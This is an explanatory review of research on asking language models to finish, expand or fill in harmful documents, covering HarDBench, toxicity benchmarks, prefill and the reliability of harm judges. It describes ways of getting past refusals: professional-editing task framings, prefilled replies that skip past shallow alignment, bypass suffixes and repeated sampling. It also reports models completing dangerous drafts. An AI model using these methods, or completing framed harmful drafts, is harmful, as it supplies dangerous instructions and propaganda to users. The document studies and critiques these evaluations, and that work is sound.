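# Asking language models to finish harmful documents

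## What does it mean to ask a model to finish a harmful document?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people use one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which its developer has trained to follow instructions but decline some, such as a request to explain how to make a bomb or to write a threatening letter. Researchers usually test this training with direct requests, which are user messages that ask for harmful content outright and supply no document. But people also bring assistants writing they have already begun. A completion request is a user message that contains part of a document and asks the model to continue it, expand it or fill in its blanks. The document may be the opening of a dangerous procedure, an extremist manifesto or an abusive letter.

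A request to finish a harmful document is difficult to handle because the harm is in the pasted text, and the same instruction could accompany a cake recipe. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that developers have mostly taught models to judge the task, and that a task like "extend this text" looks harmless if the text itself isn't considered.

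Completion requests come in three forms. A request to continue supplies a text that breaks off, perhaps mid-sentence, and asks the model to add what comes next without changing the existing words. A request to expand supplies a thin or rough draft, which may already have a beginning and an end, and the model can add material anywhere and reword what is there. *HarDBench* (Kim, Han and Chang, 2026) tests this form with 1,204 harmful drafts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks, each wrapped in a task framing (the instruction that surrounds a supplied document) that presents the job as professional editing. A request to fill blanks supplies a document with a line or bracket in place of each missing word, number or step, which fixes where the new text goes and roughly how long it is.

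These types of request overlap. A recipe whose last numbered step is empty both stops early and has a blank to fill. Chu and colleagues use an "extension" task in which they ask the model to complement and extend a passage, which involves both continuing and expanding it.

### From predicting text to answering people

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If x is the text supplied and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens that follow, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

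p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Everything a model writes comes out of this loop, refusals included.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of web pages, books, papers and code, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story about a woman who wants a job reference from an ex-colleague, and the model writes more of the story. This training rewards only plausibility. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model may properly continue a quiz question with a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, nothing in the training objective marks a dangerous continuation as worse than a safe one.

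Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Chan and colleagues describe two common stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, counting only its errors in predicting the response. In preference tuning, they show the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and raise the probability of the preferred one. If the preferred response to a harmful prompt declines to help, the model learns to refuse, which means that a refusal becomes a likely continuation of such a prompt.

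Two recent findings complicate this account slightly. Some current base models refuse some harmful requests, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, link whether a base model refuses or complies to the first tokens of its reply and the kinds of training text those tokens resemble. Instruction tuning doesn't penalize errors in predicting the user's words, but Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that the assistant's preference for harmless tasks also affects what the model predicts a user will write. That preference was small or close to zero in base models.

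A chat model receives the user's words and its own as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template separates them with special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens. The marker that opens the assistant's turn makes an answer the likely continuation. If a developer leaves that marker out, the guide warns, the model may continue the user's message instead.

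### One bread recipe, laid out three ways

A half-written recipe might read, "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast. Knead for ten minutes. Cover the dough and leave it to".

Suppose first that a base model gets these words as raw text, with nothing else except perhaps a marker for the start of a document. It must predict the token that comes after "to". "Rise" is very probable, and "rest" and "prove" are less so. The model then continues, token by token, with how long to leave the dough, how to shape the loaf and how hot the oven should be. Because it is predicting a document and has no user to answer, it may continue past the end of the recipe into a reader's comment or the next recipe in the book.

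When a user asks an assistant to complete the same unfinished recipe, the sequence opens with a marker for the user's turn, followed by a short instruction to finish the recipe, the recipe itself, a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the reply. The first token the model must predict is now the first token of a reply. It could still be "rise", but it could also be "Here", "Cover" if the model starts the broken sentence again, or the first word of a refusal. The recipe is now quoted material in someone else's message, so the model can comment on it, ask a question about it or rewrite it from the top. The recipe still influences the reply, because it remains in the context and every token of the reply depends on it.

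A prefill puts the half-written recipe at the start of the model's reply. The user's message may only ask for a bread recipe. After the marker that opens the reply, the developer inserts the first words of the recipe and adds no marker to close the reply. The model must predict the token after "to", as the base model did, but the recipe now appears as an answer already under way. The reply is past the point where a refusal would normally begin, which matters a good deal if safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a finding known as shallow alignment.

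Prefill began as an ordinary convenience. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for skipping preambles and forcing an answer into a fixed data format. Anthropic has since withdrawn it, and according to the company's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error when a request ends in a half-written assistant message. Anthropic advises developers who used prefill to resume an interrupted answer to send a completion request instead, quoting the end of that answer in the user's message and asking the model to continue. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can still prefill it, since they control the whole sequence.

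### How researchers measure compliance

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock apologies. This can count a harmful answer as a refusal because, as Chu and colleagues note, a model may apologise, write "however", and then supply the harmful content anyway. It can also count a useless answer as compliance because the answer contains no apology.

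A harmfulness score is meant to measure how harmful an answer's content is. Usually another language model scores each answer; Kim and colleagues use a scale from 1, for a harmless or refused response, to 5, for a clearly harmful one. The attack success rate is the share of prompts whose answers score at or above a stated threshold. The name implies an attacker, but a novelist or a content moderator could write the same prompt.

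It is tempting to read the attack success rate as whatever remains after the refusals. Suppose a model gives ten answers to completion requests and a judge scores them like this:

| What the answer does | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 3 | 1 |
| Deflects, and discusses the document's style | 2 | 2 |
| Continues in vague generalities | 2 | 3 |
| Finishes some of the steps and stops | 1 | 4 |
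| Finishes the document in usable detail | 2 | 5 |

The refusal rate is 30%, so 70% of the answers are not refusals. But the attack success rate is 20% if only a score of 5 counts as a success, and 50% if a 3 or higher counts. You can't work out any of these rates from the average score, which is 2.7.

Kim and colleagues' results show a gap of this kind. On direct requests, they report an average score of 4.04 for the model DeepSeek-R1-8B but an attack success rate of only 27%, counting only a score of 5 as a success. If the judge gave whole-number scores, these figures limit how often the model can have refused. Let r be the share of answers that scored 1, as a refusal would. Even if every other answer outside the 27% scored 4, the average would be 4.27 − 3r, so an average of 4.04 means r is at most about 8%. Although 73% of the answers counted as failed attacks, the model rarely refused,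 and most of its answers were harmful to some degree but scored below 5.

The opposite illusion, in which an answer counts as harmful because it isn't a refusal, is more common. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting past refusals. One method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when they checked only that refusal phrases were absent, but in just 4 when a judge assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models tested, most of the answers the team reviewed just restated the request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a yes-or-no judge whose rate of harmful verdicts on harmful prompts was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. The same judge flagged more than 60% of harmless prompts. It was detecting only non-refusal, so the study reports no attack success rate.

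Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that builds the difference in:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge's two ratings, each from 1 to 5, are rescaled to 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a willing answer that offers nothing specific or convincing. A willing answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. Souly and colleagues compared automatic measures with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own score overstated it by 0.01.

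Even with a decent judge, an attack success rate means little without its threshold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied different cutoffs to one judge's scores for the same set of answers. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and up, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. The number of tries matters too, because many studies call a prompt a success if any one of several answers passes. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Two studies of completion requests can therefore report very different rates for models that behave alike.

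### Harm the user already has, and harm the model adds

Wan and colleagues separate two questions that judges tend to conflate: whether the model did what the prompt asked, and whether the output could do harm. Completion requests need a further distinction because the prompt already contains part of the harmful text. The answer may only repeat what the user already has, by copying it, correcting its grammar or reordering it, or it may add something the user lacked, such as a missing step, a quantity or an argument. A judge who reads the answer without the prompt may give both kinds of answer a score of 5.

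A model can do harm even when it only repeats what it was given. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model translating bullying instructions from English into French, which adds no new ideas but makes the text available to new readers. Still, someone who gets their own paragraph back with better punctuation has gained little, and a high attack success rate would be much less alarming if it came from such answers than if it came from new instructions.

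Researchers have two rough measures for telling these apart. Groundedness measures how far an answer draws on the supplied text rather than the model's own knowledge. Chu and colleagues score it from 1 to 5 for the harmful answers in their tests. Translation averaged 4.94, as expected, but extension, where the model is supposed to contribute something, still averaged 4.84. Writing new posts on the document's topic averaged 3.19. Kim and colleagues instead measure a risk amplification rate, the share of cases in which the judge rates the completion as more harmful than the original draft.

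Neither groundedness nor risk amplification reliably shows whether a model has supplied what the user lacked. If the bread recipe were complete except for the oven temperature, a model could copy out the whole page and write "230 °C" in the gap. Its answer would be grounded almost entirely in the user's text, but it would also supply the one thing the baker needed. Groundedness would miss that. Risk amplification might catch it, but it could also credit the model with added harm when the answer is only longer and better organised. The draft itself is only weak evidence of what a user lacks, because people leave out things they know. These two studies had no users to ask, because Kim and colleagues had a language model write their harmful drafts, and Chu and colleagues did the same for their harmful passages.

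## Are models more likely to finish a dangerous procedure than to write one on request?

The best available evidence suggests that models are more likely to finish a dangerous procedure than to write one on request, provided the user also tells them to fill in what is missing. Kim and colleagues gave eight models dangerous topics, both as direct requests and as rough drafts to edit. On average, 35% of the direct requests and 90% of the editing requests produced an answer with the highest harmfulness score. When the models received a draft with no instruction, the figure was 28%, so a half-written procedure doesn't by itself make these models more compliant. The increase depends on the instruction, which asks for more detail than the direct requests do, so part of the gap between 35% and 90% may have little to do with the draft.

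### How HarDBench works

Kim and colleagues began with the names of explosives, controlled drugs, firearms and software products, mostly from government lists and public registers. They inserted each name into a template that asked either what the item consists of and how to make it, for explosives, drugs and firearms, or what weaknesses it commonly has and how people exploit them, for software. They added a short suffix meant to get past refusals, then used the answers from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked that each draft was plausible and dangerous.

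Of the resulting 1,204 drafts, 450 concern weapons, 304 drugs, 241 cyberattacks and 209 explosives. The team drew 100 from each domain at random for a test set of 400 and kept the rest for training experiments.

The drafts seem to lack detail more than they lack an ending. Kim and colleagues made harmless drafts in the same way, and one of them, a recipe for tofu scramble, has a list of ingredients, seven numbered steps and a closing note, but its steps are vague about sizes and proportions. Models that revised it added a size for the tofu cubes and a ratio of seasoning to tofu. HarDBench therefore mostly tests requests to expand a document, and its results may not hold for a text that breaks off.

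Each topic in the test set appears as a direct request, as a draft alone, and as a draft with a task framing. The framing presents the draft as a flawed working document and asks the model to clarify vague terms, add missing quantities, expand the steps and produce a self-contained technical text.

GPT-4o scores every answer on the five-point harmfulness scale without seeing the prompt. Background knowledge without a method scores 3, partial steps score 4, and only instructions detailed enough to carry out the activity score 5 and count as a success. The table gives each model's attack success rate, with the average harmfulness score in brackets.

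| Model | Direct request | Draft alone | Draft with task framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.75% (2.65) | 30.25% (3.42) | 80.50% (4.29) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.50% (4.03) | 38.75% (3.81) | 85.25% (4.74) |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.25% (3.57) | 39.25% (4.02) | 99.00% (4.97) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 27.00% (4.04) | 26.75% (3.67) | 84.25% (4.78) |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 37.75% (3.90) | 37.50% (3.64) | 96.25% (4.94) |
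| GPT-4o | 17.75% (2.67) | 23.50% (3.46) | 96.75% (4.87) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 33.50% (3.44) | 11.00% (3.19) | 86.75% (4.56) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.25% (4.49) | 17.75% (2.81) | 87.50% (4.56) |
| Average | 34.7% (3.60) | 28.1% (3.50) | 89.5% (4.71) |

Every model has its highest rate in the right-hand column. The rise from direct requests is smallest for Gemini-2.5-Pro, at 25 percentage points, and largest for GPT-4o, at 79. GPT-4o's result is the most striking because the model was able to recognise the danger. It had also vetted the drafts and classified them as describing something dangerous, yet when asked to edit the 400 test drafts, it produced top-scoring instructions for 387 of them.

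With task framing, the larger of the two DeepSeek-R1 models had a higher attack success rate than the smaller one, 96% against 84%. Kim and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following may strengthen a model's tendency to complete whatever it is given. But the larger model also had a higher rate on direct requests, 38% against 27%. The rate counts only responses with usable detail, so it measures ability as well as willingness, and a more capable model may score higher simply because it writes fuller instructions.

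### What the draft does on its own

The average in the middle column falls from 35% to 28%, but the two Gemini models account for the whole fall. Without them, the average rises slightly, from 30% to 33%, so the column doesn't show that drafts make models more careful in general.

Most of the other differences are small. With 400 prompts per condition, chance could produce a gap of about five or six points. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased the direct requests, the rates for the three models they retested changed by a similar amount, five to eight points, falling for LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B and rising for Qwen3-8B. The draft alone raised the rates for LLaMA3-8B and GPT-4o by less than six points, which is too little to support a conclusion. Qwen3-8B's increase of 12 points is harder to attribute to chance or wording.

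Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 62.25% to 17.75% is far too large to be noise. One explanation is that the model detects danger more readily when the dangerous text is in the prompt. Another is that the model had no task, because Kim and colleagues describe a prompt as a framing and a draft, and removing the framing leaves a document with no request. A model might reasonably respond to an unexplained recipe with a summary, a comment or a question about what the user wants, and none of those is likely to score 5.

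The scores are consistent with both explanations. If the judge gave whole numbers, an average of 2.81 with 17.75% of answers at 5 means that at most 46% of the answers scored 1, so at least a third fell between harmless and fully usable. Gemini-2.5-Pro may have declined many drafts, but it also often wrote about the dangerous subject without giving complete instructions.

The attack success rates for GPT-4o and LLaMA3-8B hardly change when a draft replaces the direct request, but their average scores rise by almost 0.8. Excluding answers that scored 5, the average rises from 2.2 to 3.0 for GPT-4o and from 1.9 to 2.7 for LLaMA3-8B. The draft seems to have put more harmful material in their answers without making many of them complete. Some of that material may be the user's own, though, since the judge can't see the draft.

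The draft-alone condition is also not quite a completion request, because the prompt contains no instruction to complete the text. HarDBench tests drafts with no instruction and drafts with a long editorial brief, but not drafts with a short request to finish the document, which is what an ordinary user would be most likely to type. The rate for that request could fall between the rates in the two columns or outside them.

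### Do the answers go beyond the draft?

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each draft with the model's answer and decide which posed the greater risk of harm or misuse. The risk amplification rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the answer.

Without task framing, the rate ranges from 52% for Mistral-7B to 93% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. With framing, it ranges from 85% for Mistral-7B to 99% for six of the other models. So the judge rated most successful answers as worse than the draft, and nearly all of them with framing.

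The published rates make sense only if Kim and colleagues left out refusals and partial answers and counted only successful answers, meaning those that had already scored 5, although they don't state this. GPT-4o's 84.04% without framing is 79 out of its 94 successful answers, and its 99.48% with framing is 385 out of 387. Fifteen of the 16 published rates match a whole number of successful answers, and most of them match no whole number out of 400.

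When given the draft without task framing, GPT-4o produced an answer that both scored 5 and was judged worse than the draft for 79 of 400 prompts, or about 20%, so the 84% figure does not mean that it made most unframed drafts worse. Across the eight models, the share of all prompts that led to such an answer was about 22% for the draft alone and 87% with task framing. These shares show how often the models added harm better than the risk amplification rates do, and the effect of framing looks larger when measured this way.

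Even so, the comparison makes the finding look stronger than it is. The judge has to name one text as more dangerous, so a model that returned every draft unchanged could still score around 50% if the judge chose arbitrarily. This makes Mistral-7B's 52% hard to interpret. The drafts were also easy to improve because a small model wrote them. Almost any stronger model could make a vague procedure more specific, but it might have little to add to a competent chemist's draft.

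Kim and colleagues publish answers that contain exact measurements and working commands, so the additions can be substantial. The scores and comparisons don't establish that the instructions would work. A language model can rate a confidently stated wrong quantity as just as dangerous as a correct one.

### Is it a fair comparison?

The largest problem is that the direct requests and the framed drafts ask for different things. The framing demands quantities, expanded steps and a text that stands on its own. The direct requests ask how to make something and leave the level of detail to the model. Since only detailed, usable instructions score 5, the framed prompts ask for exactly what the judge rewards. HarDBench fills three of the four cells that would separate the effect of the draft from the effect of asking for detail:

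| | No demand for detail | Demand for detail |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 35% | Not tested |
| Draft supplied | 28% | 90% |

The missing figure, x, is the percentage of direct requests for a detailed protocol that succeed. If both requests ask for equal detail, including a draft raises the success rate by 90 − x percentage points. If x were 35, the draft would add 55 points. If x were 90, the draft would add nothing, and HarDBench would mainly have shown that models give more detail to people who ask for it. Asking for detail could also make a direct request look more suspicious and push x below 35.

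The scores give some idea of how the framing affected each model, and the effect varied. With direct requests, 62.25% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers scored 5 and its average was 4.49, so at most 5% can have scored 1, and it was barely refusing. With framing, 87.5% scored 5 but the average was only 4.56, so the remaining answers averaged about 1.5 and at least 6% of all answers scored 1. Gemini-2.5-Pro therefore gave more refusals or harmless answers to the framed drafts than to the direct requests, even though its attack success rate rose by 25 points. The rise came from fuller answers, which a demand for detail could produce without any draft.

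GPT-4o's results are harder to explain this way. Among its answers to direct requests, those that scored below 5 averaged only 2.2, so many were refusals or generalities. With framing, just 3% of its answers scored below 5. Something in the framed prompt turned answers with little or no useful content into complete instructions, and it would be surprising if asking for more detail did that alone. But the framing introduced the professional editing role, the draft and the demand for detail all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

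The direct requests also have weaknesses. Some can be answered harmlessly, such as a question about the common weaknesses of a software product, which security textbooks also cover. A general, educational reply is neither a refusal nor a success, so it lowers the success rate for direct requests without showing that the model is careful. It is also unclear whether Kim and colleagues removed the suffix they had used on the drafting model before sending the direct requests to the eight test models. If they left it in, the 35% rate already includes an attempt to get past refusals, and the rate for plain questions would probably be lower.

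### How much depends on the judge

Kim and colleagues had Gemini-2.0-Flash rescore the answers of all eight models except DeepSeek-R1-32B. Gemini was much stricter than GPT-4o, lowering the seven models' average attack success rate from 34% to 5% for direct requests, from 27% to 6% for the draft alone, and from 89% to 66% for the draft with framing.

The framing has an effect in every model under both judges, though not always of the same size. Mistral-7B's rate with framing drops from 85% to 35% when the judge changes. The order of the other two conditions depends on the judge. On average, the rate with the draft alone is lower than with direct requests when GPT-4o is the judge, and very slightly higher when Gemini-2.0-Flash is. For most models, the direction of the difference is the same under both judges. The rate with the draft alone is lower than with direct requests for the two Gemini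 models, and higher for LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. For Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, it is higher only when Gemini-2.0-Flash is the judge.

The team also showed three people 160 pairs of answers. In each pair, GPT-4o had scored one answer 5 and the other lower. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o about which was more harmful in 95.6% of cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks answers sensibly, but it doesn't establish how harmful an answer must be to count as harmful, and the two automated judges disagree about that threshold.

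A judge can also be accurate overall and still distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic for attack success rates. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, then on average

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

A judge's true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful both for direct requests and for drafts, and the judge's true positive rate is 90% for both. If its false positive rate is 10% for direct requests and 40% for drafts, the measured rates of harmful answers are 26% and 50%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the judge's false positives, because the model gave harmful answers equally often in both conditions.

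The judge in HarDBench is given only the answer, so it may overrate an edited draft for its headings, numbered steps and technical vocabulary, much of which is copied from the user. But such errors can't plausibly explain the main result. If GPT-4o's true rate were 17.75% in both conditions, a judge that caught every harmful answer would also have to give 96% of the other answers a score of 5 to produce the reported 96.75%. Judge error could more easily explain the small differences between direct requests and unframed drafts.

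### What a matched comparison would need

Researchers should first test the missing condition by sending direct requests with the same demands for quantities, steps and completeness. They should also test a short instruction to finish the text alongside the long editorial brief, to see how much the professional framing contributes. HarDBench already makes this fairly easy because its drafts and direct requests share keywords, so researchers could compare results topic by topic.

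The judge should see the draft and score what the answer adds to it. Kim and colleagues could also have scored the drafts on the five-point scale. If a draft already rates a 4, a model needs to add only a little to produce a "success", while a model answering a direct request has to write the whole procedure. People should then label a sample of answers from each condition, since Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack method and correcting the rates where the errors differ.

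A fair comparison also gives both kinds of request the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to LLaMA 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more varied, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study that allowed one try per prompt had reported 31% for the same model, though with a different judge. Someone who wants a dangerous procedure can ask more than once, so a single direct request is a weak baseline for measuring how much extra access a draft gives. The average rates in HarDBench can't be converted into rates for repeated tries. GPT-4o's 17.75% might mean that 71 topics always succeed and the others never do, in which case asking again would not help.

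Tests should use drafts from more than one source. A model that completes drafts written by LLaMA-3-8B might respond differently to one that a person wrote, or to one that already contains most of the procedure. Varying how much of the document the user supplies would show whether the risk rises steadily as the draft becomes more complete or jumps at some point.

### Newer models

The newest models tested in HarDBench date from 2025, so its 90% figure isn't an estimate for the assistants people use now. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models since Kim and colleagues presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. The nearest test is Chu and colleagues' extension task, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro gave harmful responses to about a third of the supplied texts. Those texts contain hate, harassment, violence, sexual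 material and self-harm, and a different judge scored the answers, so the result can't be used to update HarDBench's figure.

Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers images, agents that take actions, attacks written by other models, and difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists the model-written attacks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't describe any of these tests as asking the model to complete or edit a user's harmful document. Some of the conversations and attacks may well do so, but the card doesn't report those results separately.

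Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides harmful requests into single messages and longer conversations, with no separate category for requests to finish a document. A pasted draft would count as a single message. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it handled them better with the safety instructions in the Claude app.

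General scores like these are a poor substitute for a direct test, because a model can refuse almost all direct requests and still complete most drafts. When Kim and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on direct requests alone, its attack success rate fell from 47.5% to zero on direct requests but rose from 85% to 90% on framed drafts.

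## What happens with unfinished manifestos and abusive letters?

A model can make an unfinished manifesto or abusive letter more harmful just by continuing it in fluent prose, because the harm lies in what the text urges and whom it insults or threatens. Finishing a dangerous procedure is harder because the model has to supply facts, and one wrong quantity can make the result useless.

Chu and colleagues found an average rate of about a third when GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro extended many kinds of harmful text. The rate was probably lower for hateful texts and higher for threatening ones. But the team didn't cut the texts short or set out to include letters, and nobody seems to have tested unfinished abusive letters specifically. Manifestos have a longer record of testing.

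### Manifestos before refusal training

In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could use GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, to write propaganda. They collected manifestos, speeches and political books from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, meaning they continued the model's training on just those texts. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie (2019) describe the work in an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

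They then gave every copy the same half-sentence, which could have opened an essay from any political camp. They used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt, did this three times and joined the four pieces together. Each new prompt was only a sentence long, so any consistency in the politics had to come mostly from the fine-tuning. The outputs largely kept to each copy's ideology. The white-supremacist copy sometimes argued the opposite case for a few lines, probably because one of its source manifestos sets out opponents' arguments in order to rebut them, and the model had learned to predict those passages too.

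A year later, GPT-3 made the fine-tuning unnecessary. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, report that training GPT-2 on manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and that the trained model's output always sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3 they could use few-shot prompting, in which the user gives the model a few examples of the desired text and it continues the pattern. Given the first paragraph of a mass shooter's manifesto, GPT-3 produced polemics in various styles. It also extended threads from a neo-Nazi forum, writing posts for several different users.

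GPT-3's answers about the QAnon conspiracy theory depended on the examples in the prompt. When McGuffie and Newhouse gave no examples and asked whether QAnon was a military intelligence official, GPT-3 replied that there was no evidence for it. When they began the prompt with three questions answered in a believer's voice, GPT-3 replied that he was. The model was the same both times, but the document it was continuing was different.

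GPT-3 was a base model, with no training that would have made it likely to refuse. The protections came from OpenAI, which controlled who could use its hosted service and for what. McGuffie and Newhouse thought those measures were strong and worried more about copies that other people might run without filters. They took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt rather than picking the best of many. But they published no success rates, and they left it to later studies to test whether readers would think a person had written such text.

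### Half-sentences from the web

Researchers first measured rates on much shorter texts. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had base models continue the first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API, which defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the half-sentences that were already toxic, and for 50% of those that weren't.

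*DecodingTrust* (2023) turned this into a test of completion requests by putting each half-sentence in a user's message, after an instruction to continue it. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both post-trained, on about 1,200 toxic half-sentences. In 25 tries at each, GPT-3.5 wrote something toxic at least once for 32% of them and GPT-4 for 31%, compared with 100% for GPT-3. The two newer models sometimes declined and mentioned the offensive language, but instructions designed to defeat their safeguards raised both models' rates to nearly 100%.

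The contrast with GPT-3 is a little exaggerated. *DecodingTrust* used prompts marked as challenging in the original dataset. These seem to be the roughly 1,200 prompts for which Gehman and colleagues reported that all five of their base models produced at least one highly toxic continuation. GPT-3 was one of the five, so its 100% result was almost guaranteed.

Still, base models that weren't used to choose the prompts do about as badly. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran the same prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small open models. The rate fell from 99% in the base version to 63% in the instruction-tuned version for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.5% to 79% for Mistral 7B. Post-training clearly helped these models, but much less than it seems to have helped GPT-4.

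A rerun found far lower numbers for at least some newer open models. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to continue the same half-sentences in about 150 words and measured the share of all answers that were toxic. The share was 3% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 7% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The same Llama model scored 63% in one study and 3% in the other, and much of the gap could come from how the studies counted. If 3.2% of a model's single answers are toxic, up to 56% of prompts will produce at least one toxic answer in 25 tries. That share is lower if the toxic answers cluster on a few prompts. Zhang and colleagues define their percentage loosely, but it seems closer to the share of prompts that ever produced a toxic answer than to the share of answers that were toxic. Perspective API may also have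 changed between the two studies. *TriEval* (2026) warns that relying on an outside service makes such scores hard to reproduce.

Kini and colleagues were mainly interested in reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave toxic continuations 33% of the time, nearly five times the rate of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But the effect depends on the training method. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 28% to 8% in a version that learned its reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. All the models in this rerun are small. Kini and colleagues found no toxicity tests in the technical reports for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

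For manifestos, the toxicity score itself is a bigger problem, because a writer can call for the expulsion of a minority in polite sentences that a tool designed to detect rudeness may miss. Results on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtler statements about minority groups, suggest that this matters. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small instruction-tuned models produced toxic text for 34% to 40% of ToxiGen prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 3% in the rerun, had the highest rate. The two studies measured toxicity differently, so the subtler prompts may explain only part of the difference.

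### Harmful texts in ordinary tasks

Chu and colleagues used longer texts, averaging 311 tokens, and a wider range of instructions. They had a language model without safety training write 50 harmful questions in each of ten categories, then five answers to each question. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that sorts text into categories of harm, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, which became the test texts. The team paired each text with each of nine ordinary tasks and sent every pair to nine models. The same filter then labelled the models' answers as harmful or harmless.

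| What the model had to do | Answers labelled harmful | Groundedness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text into Chinese | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarise it | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explain it with examples | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Write a story based on it | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Polish it | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| Complement and extend it | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Suggest ways to spread its ideas | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in its style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
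| Write posts about that group on its topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

Extending a text is the task closest to a completion request, and it drew the fewest harmful answers of the tasks that work directly on the text. This may be because a translation has to reproduce everything, while a model extending a text can soften it, add a warning or change the subject. The percentages don't separate those answers from refusals.

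Models also varied widely around the 26.8% average for extension. Llama 3 gave harmful answers for 1.3% of the texts, GPT-4 Turbo for 12.0%, Gemini-3-Pro for 33.2%, GPT-5.2 for 35.4%, Qwen3 for 43.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 51.2%. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers almost three times as often as GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model about two years older.

The filter agreed with human labels on about 81% of a sample of answers, so the 27% rate could be far off. The filter also selected the test texts, so an answer that copies a text is very likely to count as harmful, while one that continues the same argument in milder language may not.

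### Which texts the models went along with

Chu and colleagues compared categories by giving each text a score from 0 to 9, the number of the nine tasks that produced a harmful answer. Averaged over all models, hate scored 0.88, harassment 1.76, harassment with threats 2.03 and graphic violence 4.81. By this measure, models seem fairly careful with the kind of content found in manifestos and abusive letters.

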